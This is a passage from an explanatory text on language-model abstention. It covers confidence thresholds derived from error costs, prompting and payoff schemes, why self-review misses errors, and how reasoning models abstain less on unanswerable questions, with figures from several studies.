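After a model estimates the chance that its answer is right, it still needs a threshold for deciding whether to show the answer. The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. For the coal coke question, a 60% chance may be good enough in a quiz but far too low for an engineer sizing a furnace.

### The threshold that follows from the cost

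Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points (c no longer stands for the corruption rate). If an answer has a probability p of being right, showing it earns on average

p − (1 − p)c.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when

p > c/(1 + c).

If an error loses 1 point, as in effective reliability, the model should answer whenever its probability of being right is above 0.5. A penalty of 3 points raises this threshold to 0.75, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 0.90. Some scoring schemes also reward abstention. If abstaining earns g points and an error loses c points, the threshold becomes (c + g)/(c + 1). A reward of 0.75 with no penalty for errors therefore gives the same threshold as a penalty of 3 with no reward.

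The rule assumes that p is the real chance of being right. A model that outputs 92% for a group of answers would answer at all three penalty levels, even if only 65% of those answers were correct.

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Best action at a real 65% | Average score if the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Answer | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Abstain | −0.40 |
| 9 | 0.90 | Abstain | −2.50 |

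Inflated confidence does the most harm when errors carry the largest penalty. With a penalty of 1 point, the inflated rating does no harm, because 65% accuracy is still above the threshold for answering. With a penalty of 9 points, each of these answers loses 2.5 points on average, while abstaining would have lost nothing.

### Leaving the threshold to the model

When a prompt permits abstention without setting a confidence threshold, the threshold is left to the model and varies widely between models. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know the answer. On PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. Without that instruction, all three answered at least 96%.

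*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* estimates that Google's Gemma 27B had a threshold of 38.6% confidence, at which it was as likely to answer as to abstain. By the formula above, that threshold is best when an error loses about 0.63 points, so the model behaved as if a wrong answer did less harm than a right one did good.

Sterner wording can shift the threshold, as Kirichenko and colleagues also found with a system prompt. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 2,900 multiple-choice questions from PopQA, the academic test MMLU, and a new set about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India. Every question had a fifth option, "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of them, the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, so the fifth option was the right choice.

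The strict clause warns that any wrong answer can have extremely negative effects and tells the model to pick the fifth option "if you have the slightest suspicion that you might be unaware of the answer". An "extreme" version adds "I will be imprisoned and fined for creating a subpar QA system". In a separate condition, chain-of-thought prompting, the model had to write out its reasoning step by step before choosing.

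The table gives percentages for the largest and smallest of the six models. Its last column is the signal-detection measure, calculated here from abstentions on the two kinds of question.

| Model and questions | Prompt | Correct, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | Standard | 77.0 | 2.4 | 26.0 | 1.33 |
| | Strict clause | 75.0 | 3.2 | 38.6 | 1.56 |
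| | Step by step | 80.8 | 4.0 | 39.4 | 1.48 |
| | Both | 79.2 | 7.8 | 59.0 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Carnatic music | Standard | 48.0 | 7.8 | 32.8 | 0.97 |
| | Strict clause | 42.6 | 17.2 | 50.8 | 0.97 |
| | Step by step | 40.2 | 39.9 | 67.1 | 0.70 |
| | Both | 32.8 | 53.4 | 84.8 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | Standard | 46.6 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 0.44 |
| | Strict clause | 26.6 | 57.0 | 71.4 | 0.39 |

On the music questions, the strict clause made GPT-4 Turbo abstain more often without improving its discrimination. When the clause was combined with step-by-step reasoning, the model lost almost a third of its correct answers. Mistral 7B lost even more, and its discrimination didn't improve either.

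GPT-4 Turbo did better on MMLU. Reasoning step by step raised both its correct answers and its abstentions on unanswerable questions, which a stricter threshold alone would not do. A model that works out the answer first can abstain if none of the options matches it. Discrimination was highest with both changes, but with 500 questions of each kind, the gain over the standard prompt could still be due to chance. The clearest improvement was on PopQA, where the clause alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's abstentions on unanswerable questions from 84% to 98%. It also cut correct answers from 91% to 87%, and discrimination rose from about 2.4 to 3.1.

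These values probably understate how well the models judged themselves, because under fixed labels, abstaining on an answerable question counts as a mistake even when the model was right to abstain. The fifth option also combines two judgements, since a model should choose it both when it has no idea of the answer and when it is sure that every other option is wrong.

A developer can't assume that harsher language produces a stricter threshold. On the unanswerable MMLU questions, replacing the strict clause with the extreme one raised GPT-4 Turbo's abstentions from 39% to 44%, but lowered Mistral 7B's from 71% to 30% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 9% to 2%. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions confused the weaker models.

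### Tuning the threshold on held-out questions

Alternatively, the model can supply only a rating and a program can apply the threshold. The developer collects ratings on questions with known answers, calculates the average score at each possible cut-off, and uses the highest-scoring cut-off for new questions. This corrects for inflated confidence without measuring the inflation, because the scores reflect how often the answers were right. It doesn't change how the answers are ranked, so it cannot make the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

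The developer must choose the cut-off using different questions from those used to report the result. Madhusudhan and colleagues also asked for confidence from 1 to 5 and treated every answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. They chose 3 because it gave the best performance for all their models. Choosing the cut-off this way favours the method, but the method still did not consistently beat the plain prompt.

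A cut-off also has to suit the model. In the study by Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's ratings covered much of the scale, while GPT-4o mini rated most of the answers it gave between 0.9 and 1.0, including many wrong ones. A cut-off of 0.8 would screen out many of GPT-5 mini's answers but hardly any of GPT-4o mini's.

If a developer needs a guarantee, Zong and colleagues describe a cautious procedure:

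1. Fix a list of 101 possible cut-offs in advance, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.
2. For each cut-off, count the held-out answers it would accept and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, strict enough that all 101 bounds hold together with 95% probability.
4. Use the most permissive cut-off whose bound is below the target, or reject every answer if there is none.

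The guarantee requires a fair amount of data. By their formula, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 149 accepted answers with no errors, though 59 would be enough if the developer had committed to one cut-off beforehand. The guarantee also holds only if future questions resemble the held-out ones, which is a strong assumption for a general chatbot.

### Stating the stakes in the prompt

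A developer without labelled questions can tell the model how its answer will be scored and let it work out when to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed this as a change to benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which corresponds to c = 0 and a threshold of 0, so guessing never lowers a model's expected score, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

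They propose adding a confidence target to each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This penalty is the earlier formula rearranged, and targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper gives the second penalty as 2, which does not fit its own formula.) They argue that the target must be explicit because no single policy is best when the penalty is unstated. With a stated penalty, the best policy at every target is to abstain whenever the chance of being right is below t.

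Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An examiner can test for it by comparing how often the model answers correctly and incorrectly at several confidence targets, without asking it for a probability. Kalai and colleagues proposed the prompt but did not test whether models follow it.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how the scoring can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, yet scored slightly above GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy. When the scoring was stated in the questions, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. The same model can therefore guess when guessing raises its score and abstain in ordinary use, but this doesn't show whether it became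 better at recognising its errors.

Other models did not abstain more when wrong answers carried larger penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models from several families on grade-school mathematics, graduate-level science questions and Humanity's Last Exam. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose between 0.1 and 100 points, a range that should raise the confidence threshold for answering from 0.09 to 0.99. The models answered nearly every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. Announcing a penalty thus changed neither discrimination nor the threshold the models applied, which makes it harder to attribute the low abstention rates in the study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues to the lack of a penalty alone.

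Wang and colleagues then had a program apply the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano went from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. But every score was still below 0, which is what a model would have scored by refusing every question. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% with a calibration error of about 0.50, so many wrong answers passed even a high threshold. A threshold tuned on held-out questions would have allowed for this, while the textbook formula assumes the ratings are accurate.

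The models' decisions agreed fairly well with their stated confidence up to a penalty of 5 and much less from 10 onwards. A policy of always answering would explain this drop more simply than the shift into unstable behaviour that Wang and colleagues describe. Six of the ten models had an average confidence between 0.85 and 0.94. With such ratings, always answering looks consistent at a penalty of 5, where the threshold is 0.83, and inconsistent at a penalty of 10, where it is 0.91.

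Part of the difficulty may be turning a penalty into a threshold. *Causal Evidence* reports that Gemma 27B did become more selective when its prompt stated a higher threshold. It overreacted, requiring about 15 more points of confidence for every 10 points added to the threshold. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it favours prompts that state both the threshold and the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues' do.

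### Confidence, payoffs and principles in one prompt

In a single prompt, Zong and colleagues asked the model for a confidence between 0 and 1, told it that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4, and gave it five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". The scores imply a confidence threshold of 0.70 for answering. After an "I don't know", the model added its best guess in the same reply, which the researchers used to judge whether the abstention had prevented an error.

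The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA as the elements were added. The last two columns are calculated from the catch and false-alarm rates. A lower threshold means the model abstains more readily.

| Method | Coverage | Reliable accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Discrimination | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 78.0% | 0.88 | 0.53 | 1.08 | −0.62 |
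| Confidence, with payoffs of 1 and −1 | 85% | 51.4% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| The same, plus 0.4 for abstaining | 69% | 58.2% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus five principles | 56% | 64.5% | 0.64 | 0.19 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| Confidence only, cut-off set by a program | 56% | 67.7% | 0.66 | 0.18 | 1.34 | 0.26 |

The study's main measure is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. It rose from 0.21 to 0.38 when the reward was added to the prompt, and to 0.44 when the principles were added as well. Zong and colleagues interpret this as better-targeted abstention. For GPT-5 mini, though, most of the rise came from the threshold. At a given level of discrimination, the measure is highest when the threshold is at zero, so it improves whenever a model that abstains too rarely starts to abstain more. Discrimination improved a little with the reward and did not improve further with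 the principles.

Removing one element at a time also suggests that the elements have different effects. Without the payoffs, coverage rose to 76% and reliable accuracy fell to 57%, but discrimination stayed at about 1.3. Without the request for confidence, coverage dropped to 25% and discrimination to about 1.0, close to its value when the model was only given permission to abstain. (Both discrimination values are approximate because they come from rounded figures.) Stating a confidence seems to have helped GPT-5 mini tell its right answers from its wrong ones, while the payoffs and principles mainly determined how often it abstained.

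The model reacted far more to the presence of a reward than to its size. Adding 0.2 points for abstaining cut coverage from 85% to 69%. Raising the reward to 0.8 should move the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90, but coverage fell only to 65%. With the principles included, there was no consistent trend. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 changed the catch rate from 0.48 to 0.47. With 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a correct answer, the model should never have answered, but it still gave 68% of its correct answers.

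The announced payoffs can also be used to score the model's decisions. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini averaged 0.34 points per question, while always abstaining would have earned 0.40. The model should have answered only when it had at least a 70% chance of being right, but only 64.5% of its answers were right. The bare permission to say "I don't know" would have earned about 0.45 if scored the same way. Zong and colleagues regard it as impractical because the model then answers so few questions, which is reasonable if coverage matters more than these payoffs imply.

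Other models gained more. The next table compares the full prompt with abstaining whenever a confidence rating, collected without payoffs or principles in the prompt, falls below a cut-off. The cut-off is chosen so that both methods answer the same share of questions.

| Model | Questions | Coverage | Reliable accuracy, cut-off | Reliable accuracy, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | PopQA | 56% | 67.7% | 64.5% |
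| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | PopQA | 71% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | PopQA | 45% | 42.9% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | SimpleQA Verified | 74% | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | SimpleQA Verified | 83% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | SimpleQA Verified | 48% | 6.7% | 9.2% |

Only Llama's gain on PopQA is both clear and sizeable. Coverage is equal, so the gain cannot come from a stricter threshold. The full prompt helped Llama choose better answers to show. Gemini's difference is within sampling error on both sets, and GPT-5 mini did better with the simple cut-off on PopQA. Zong and colleagues report that on PopQA the full prompt improved their main measure by an average of 28.7% over the cut-off. That average combines an 8% fall for GPT-5 mini with rises of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama.

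Even Gemini's 16% may overstate the benefit, because the measure depends on the hidden guesses that the model adds after abstaining. With bare permission to abstain, Gemini answered about 70% of the PopQA questions and got 67.5% of those right. With the full prompt, it again answered about 70% and got 67.8% right, a difference a user would hardly notice. Yet the measure rose from 0.31 to 0.38, because the share of hidden guesses that were right fell from 31% to 22%, which made the abstentions look better chosen.

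The full prompt scored higher on this measure than versions that lacked the principles or the reward in 14 of 15 combinations of five models and three question sets. The exception was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA Verified, where adding the principles raised the catch rate from 35% to 45% but also raised the share of correct answers withheld from 17% to 33%. On the easier TriviaQA, the three stronger models already made few errors, and their reliable accuracy barely changed. Llama's error rate on TriviaQA fell from 43% to 29% once the prompt asked for confidence and stated the payoffs for right and wrong answers, but it still answered 99.5% of the questions. Abstention cannot explain that drop, so the new prompt must have changed the answers or how the model wrote them.

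## Why reconsidering often fails to reveal an error

No threshold or payoff can help if a model rates its wrong answers as highly as its right ones. A common explanation for such ratings is that the author of the answer and its judge are the same model. The argument has four steps:

1. A wrong answer often comes from a false belief, meaning a wrong association that the model picked up in training.
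2. When the model reviews the answer, it has the same weights as before. Without a search engine or another tool, it also has no new information about the world.
3. The false belief therefore affects the review too.
4. Since the draft agrees with that belief, the model tends to approve it.

If a model has wrongly learned that coal coke yields 28.0 million Btu per short ton, asking it whether that figure is right only draws on the same faulty memory.

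The first step doesn't hold for every error, because many wrong answers are guesses. Suppose P(True) equals the share of samples in which the model gives an answer, and the model abstains when P(True) is below 0.5. It would then withhold 28.0 if it had learned no particular figure and gave that answer in only 20% of its samples, but not if it gave it in 95%. Reviewing an answer should therefore expose guesses more often than misconceptions. Phalod's results fit this prediction, since filtering answers by P(True) removed far more of the errors on science questions than on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions.

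The argument also doesn't require a model to be worse at spotting its own mistakes than those of others. Kadavath and colleagues found that models had more trouble judging their own samples than human-written answers, but the difference seemed to depend mostly on how capable the writer of the answer was. Another model that had learned the same wrong figure would be just as likely to approve 28.0.

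### When checking is easier than answering

The usual reply is that the same knowledge can support a different and easier calculation. To solve x³ + x = 130, a model has to search for a number, but to check the answer 5 it only has to add 125 and 5. A mistake in the search doesn't carry over into the check. Similarly, a model that has multiplied 48 by 27 can check the result by subtracting 2 × 27 from 50 × 27. The same advantage probably explains why revision worked so well on the logic puzzles that Stav and colleagues used. Recalculating doesn't help if the model has misread the problem, though, because both calculations then start from the same mistake.

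With facts, the nearest equivalent is the difference between recall and recognition. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to human memory, where people can recognise a name they could not have recalled. A language model might likewise fail to produce the author of an obscure novel but give the right name a high probability when that name is in its context. There is much less to recognise in a number. A model with a rough sense of scale might rule out 280 million Btu for the coal coke question, but not 28.0 million.

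Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models are better at checking factual answers than at producing them. An earlier test of Qwen-2 on Natural Questions found no such advantage. *The Future of Facts* attributes this result to the training data covering the tested facts well, rather than to a general lack of the advantage.

In reasoning tasks, the abilities to solve problems and to check solutions seem to overlap. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained three models only to judge their own solutions, and their answers on six benchmarks became about as accurate as those of models trained only to produce solutions. This result fits the idea that a model's checking has the same flaws as its solving. It also means that training can improve a model's checking, which a prompt alone may not do.

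### Choosing among its own answers

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models are better at choosing among their own answers than at producing them. Each model sampled several answers to a question, then saw them all and chose the one it judged best. The score for producing was the accuracy of one sample picked at random, and the score for choosing was the accuracy of the model's choice. If the two scores are equal, the model chose no better than chance.

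The researchers ran 14 models on grade-school mathematics, trivia, TruthfulQA and a test of following instructions. The table shows percent accuracy, first for a random sample and then for the model's choice. A TruthfulQA answer counted as correct only if it was both true and informative.

| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2, 8.6 | 37.1, 20.2 | 30.5, 25.8 |
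| Llama 2 70B Chat | 42.5, 36.6 | 47.8, 46.2 | 48.6, 49.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 76.9, 77.9 | 48.7, 49.3 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.3, 76.4 | 67.1, 69.2 | 65.7, 66.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6, 94.3 | 79.9, 80.1 | 77.4, 79.1 |

Choosing among samples was significantly better than picking one at random in only two combinations of model and task, both on trivia, where GPT-3.5 gained 2.1 points and the base version of Llama 2 70B gained 3.2. Stronger models tended to do slightly better, but their gains were small. Some of the losses may come from the scoring, which treated a reply in the wrong format as choosing the worst sample. Adding more examples or written reasoning to the prompt made little difference for the Llama 2 Chat models.

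In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced a model's own wrong answers to trivia questions with correct answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided its wrong answers to mathematics problems by 100. The models then chose much better. They could follow the instructions and reject bad answers, so their difficulty was with errors they found plausible enough to make themselves. This agrees with the shared-error argument, although any judge would find implausible answers easier to reject.

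The main result is less discouraging for abstention than it looks, because choosing among samples can change the score only when some are right and others wrong. If 10% of the questions have such a mixture, with half the samples right, perfect choices add only 5 points over choosing at random. Questions on which every sample is wrong, where abstaining would be most useful, can't affect this difference. A model could therefore rate its answers to those questions as probably wrong and still score no better than random choice. PaLM 2's self-evaluations on TruthfulQA, for example, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

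### Passing a question to a teammate

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested whether models act on what they know about their own ability, without asking them to report their confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. The prompt includes a record of earlier questions, so the model can see how good the teammate is. Delegating is like abstaining, except that its value depends on how good the teammate is.

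The questions came from SimpleQA and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Both sets had a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The models dated from early 2024 to August 2025. Each model first answered the questions without the option to delegate. Ackerman then measured how closely the decision to keep a question matched a correct answer in that first run, after allowing for surface features such as topic, length and rated difficulty. The measure, a partial correlation, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

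Many models scored significantly above 0, but the highest score across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3, so correctness explained at most about 9% of the variation that the surface features left unexplained. A second measure replaced correctness with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the options. The best model scored nearly 0.5 on this measure. The models therefore used their own uncertainty somewhat better than the first measure suggests, but that uncertainty predicted errors poorly, with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

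A team could match its better member's score by always answering or always delegating. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 beat both policies, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most of the other teams scored well below their better member.

Reconsidering often fails partly because models judged difficulty by unreliable cues. Several were more likely to delegate questions to a teammate when the answer was a number, although they had answered those questions more accurately than average. Ackerman also asked the models how many college-educated people would know each answer. Combined with surface features of the questions, these estimates often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own correctness did. A model may therefore answer a question because it looks easy for people, even when the model would get it wrong. Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record.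 OpenAI's models were especially inclined to answer, which suggests that they required too little confidence before answering.

The Second Chance Game tested whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt stated that the model's earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could predict its earlier answer could avoid repeating it. Because any change of prompt alters some answers, a control prompt stated only that the earlier answer had been lost. Compared with this control, the best models changed their answers about half as much as they should have. A model may therefore repeat an answer even when the prompt states that it is wrong.

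### The share of samples that are correct

The effect of reflection may also depend on how often the model initially gets a question right. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) reports experiments with a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The model wrote four independent answers to each question and criticised each one separately. It then saw all the answers and critiques together and wrote a final answer. The prompts therefore never implied that an earlier answer was wrong, which repeated questioning can do.

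On TruthfulQA, an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answers rose from 66.8 to 72.8. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%. Accuracy was 80.8% when the model received its four answers without the critiques, so the critiques seem to have caused the drop.

Yang then divided the HotpotQA questions by human difficulty rating and by the share of the model's samples that were correct. On easy questions, reflection helped only when most but not all of the samples were wrong. On medium questions, it helped when most or all were wrong and usually hurt when at least half were right. On hard questions, it helped even when three of the four samples were right, and hurt only when all four were.

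Even random changes would produce some of this pattern, because a new answer can't make things worse when every sample is wrong or better when every sample is right. The effect of difficulty is more informative. In a second experiment with ten answers per question, Yang also included answers to slightly altered versions of the questions to get more errors at every level of difficulty. Reflection stopped helping once about 20% of the answers were correct on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones.

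When the model combined its sampled answers without the critiques, it usually gave the one that most samples supported. The critiques also made it depart from the majority more often, which produces a wrong answer when the majority is right.

A developer can't apply this result directly, because the share of correct samples is unknown for a new question. Yang suggests using agreement between samples as a rough guide, since reflection is unlikely to help when they agree. But a firm misconception also makes the samples agree, so a developer who followed this advice would miss the errors covered by the shared-error argument. The model also had no option to abstain, so the experiments measured only the accuracy of its final answers.

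### Longer reasoning and unanswerable questions

Longer reasoning might help where a short review fails. AbstentionBench, the collection of 20 datasets introduced in the first section, tested this on questions that have no determinate answer. Its more than 35,000 questions also include answerable ones. To cover mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from three standard tests and deleted everything before the final question.

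The 20 models tested included versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral, OLMo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Two other reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, were built from ordinary models that were also tested, so comparing each with its original isolates the effect of the extra training. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 isolates that effect less well, since they may differ in other ways. The abstention rate in the table is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, averaged over the datasets.

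| Ordinary model, reasoning model | Accuracy | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 Distill | 0.78, 0.81 | 0.66, 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, s1.1 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.71, 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, o1 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.69, 0.66 |

The first two reasoning models answered more questions correctly but abstained far less often. Their abstention rate fell by an average of 24 percentage points, which the study reports as 24%. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. Model size made almost no difference to abstention, with rates of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68 for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

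Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards definite correct answers. In Tülu 3, a family of models with published versions from each stage of training, the stage that used such rewards lowered the abstention rate by 1 to 2 points. This drop fits their explanation but is much smaller than the losses in the table.

When s1.1 could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention rate stayed level on one set of problems and fell on another. Changing o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect.

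The models' reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. In one problem, s1.1 had to work out how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down when it was 3 metres above the ground. The researchers had removed details from the original problem, such as the ladder's length. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing. It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, tested the answer options against its assumptions, and chose 6√2 metres per second. When the researchers scored the reasoning together with the answer, they counted more abstentions, including more on answerable questions, because these models express doubt about those too.

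The scoring may have influenced these results. After s1.1 finished reasoning, the program added "Final Answer:", which might discourage a model from asking for the ladder's length. A small Llama model decided which replies were abstentions and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt also included the label for whether the model should have abstained, which could have made the abstentions look more accurate than they were. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the benchmark sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. It doesn't reward a model for abstaining on an answerable question that it would get wrong.

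A longer system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's question, made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in needless abstentions. It told them to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to "ask for clarification instead of providing an answer" when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend the prompt as a practical aid but doubt that it improves a model's reasoning about uncertainty. Because the models already rarely abstained needlessly, a lower threshold for abstaining could by itself explain much of the gain.

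### A true answer to a faulty question

Asking whether an answer is true can miss a fault in the question, because the prompt "Is the proposed answer true?" directs attention to the answer and presupposes that the question has one. The prednisone question omits the dog's weight, but a model might assume 20 kg without stating it and draft the answer 100 mg. On review, it multiplies the prescribed 5 mg/kg by 20 kg and gets 100 mg again. The calculation is correct, so the model may well choose "True", although the dose could be dangerous for a smaller dog.

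Ambiguity causes a similar problem. If the model drafts 2006 for the *Casino Royale* question, it can reasonably judge that answer "True", because one film of that name came out in 2006. But that judgment doesn't show whether the user meant that film.

When a question has a false premise, by contrast, the draft answer usually contains a false claim. Asked in AbstentionBench when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, OLMo 7B answered that Orwell began it in 1938. A review could catch this error if the model knows that Mark Twain wrote the book, since no date would make the answer true.

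To detect missing details and ambiguity, the prompt needs a separate instruction, such as "State whether the question gives enough information for a single answer." Placing this instruction before the model drafts an answer helps because there is no plausible draft to influence the assessment. The instruction doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Ren, Wang and colleagues included a question about solvability in their prompt, and their models still confused faults in the question with the models' own limits.

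### Newer reasoning models

Open reasoning models from late 2025 and 2026 still show the loss of abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) compared ordinary and reasoning versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The test questions came from AbstentionBench and from school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. The prompt warned the reasoning models that information might be missing and told them to abstain and stop as soon as they found that it was.

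Every reasoning model was still less accurate at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were on average better at abstaining. All the reasoning models also abstained less accurately than the 83 people in a comparison study, although the people chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models were scored on free-form replies.

The reasoning models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept going. As with the ladder, they seem to have more trouble acting on the fault than noticing it. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained the models further, penalising reasoning that continued past this point. On average, this improved abstention by 14.7% and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

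*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their responses, compared with 4% to 28% for other models, but the two groups scored about the same on calibration. When a model expresses doubt more often, its doubts are therefore not necessarily a better indication of which answers are wrong.

Users can switch reasoning on or off in some newer models, which allows a cleaner comparison because the weights stay the same. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 13 such models on 300 questions about items added to the game *Minecraft* after March 2025. The models could not look anything up, so the correct response was to abstain for lack of information. Switching reasoning on significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention in eight models, by 14 percentage points on average, and significantly raised it in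 none.

Most of the lost abstentions became denials that the item existed. For example, one question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides (the answer is 4). Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on, treated its lack of information about the item as an error in the question. It replied that the item is "not a recognized item in the game" and so provides 0, even though its prompt included pages about other horse armor.

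Whether this counts as a failure to abstain depends on the scoring. When Thakur and colleagues counted such denials as abstentions, the result for reasoning changed. AbstentionBench generally counts a rejected premise as an abstention, so the two benchmarks measure slightly different losses.

The same study tested a form of self-assessment in which the model judged whether five passages retrieved from the game's wiki were sufficient or whether it needed another search, up to twice. Compared with a single search without this judgement, self-assessment significantly reduced correct abstention in 30 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. It barely improved accuracy on other questions, from 68.5% to 69.3%. The extra passages may be partly responsible for the drop in abstention, because supplying ten passages instead of five also reduced it.

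Switching reasoning on doesn't always have a large effect. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that it made Qwen models only slightly less likely to abstain on medical questions and slightly more accurate.

The evidence is less direct for the leading commercial models of late 2026. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* tested eight of them at high reasoning effort on 194 multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared once with the correct option and once with a wrong option in its place, and the model could always choose to abstain. The table gives percentages for four of the models. The first results column is an approximation calculated from the published scores.

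| Model | Chose the correct option when offered | Abstained, correct option offered | Abstained, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 36.1 | 46.9 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34 | 63.0 | 74.1 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

The eight models had very different thresholds for abstaining, but removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Ignorance can't fully explain this, because ChatGPT 5.6 Sol chose the correct option on 58% of the questions, far more than guessing would give, yet abstained on just 2% when that option was removed. It seems to have picked the best option available without checking whether it was good enough. The study didn't run the models with less reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning made this worse. No expert checked the questions, so some of the options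 marked wrong may be defensible.

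## How reflection compares with other ways of deciding

Asking a model to judge its own draft is one way to tell whether the draft may be wrong. A developer can also check the probabilities the model assigned while writing it, ask the question again to see whether the answer changes, train a separate program to spot errors, or have several reviewers comment. Studies since 2024 have tested such methods and a reflection prompt on the same questions.

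Token probability requires the least extra computation of these signals, because the model calculates it anyway when generating an answer. The interface must return the probabilities, however. For the coal coke question, a program averages the probabilities of the tokens in "28.0" and abstains if the average is below a threshold. As with verbalized confidence, the developer tunes this threshold on questions with known answers.

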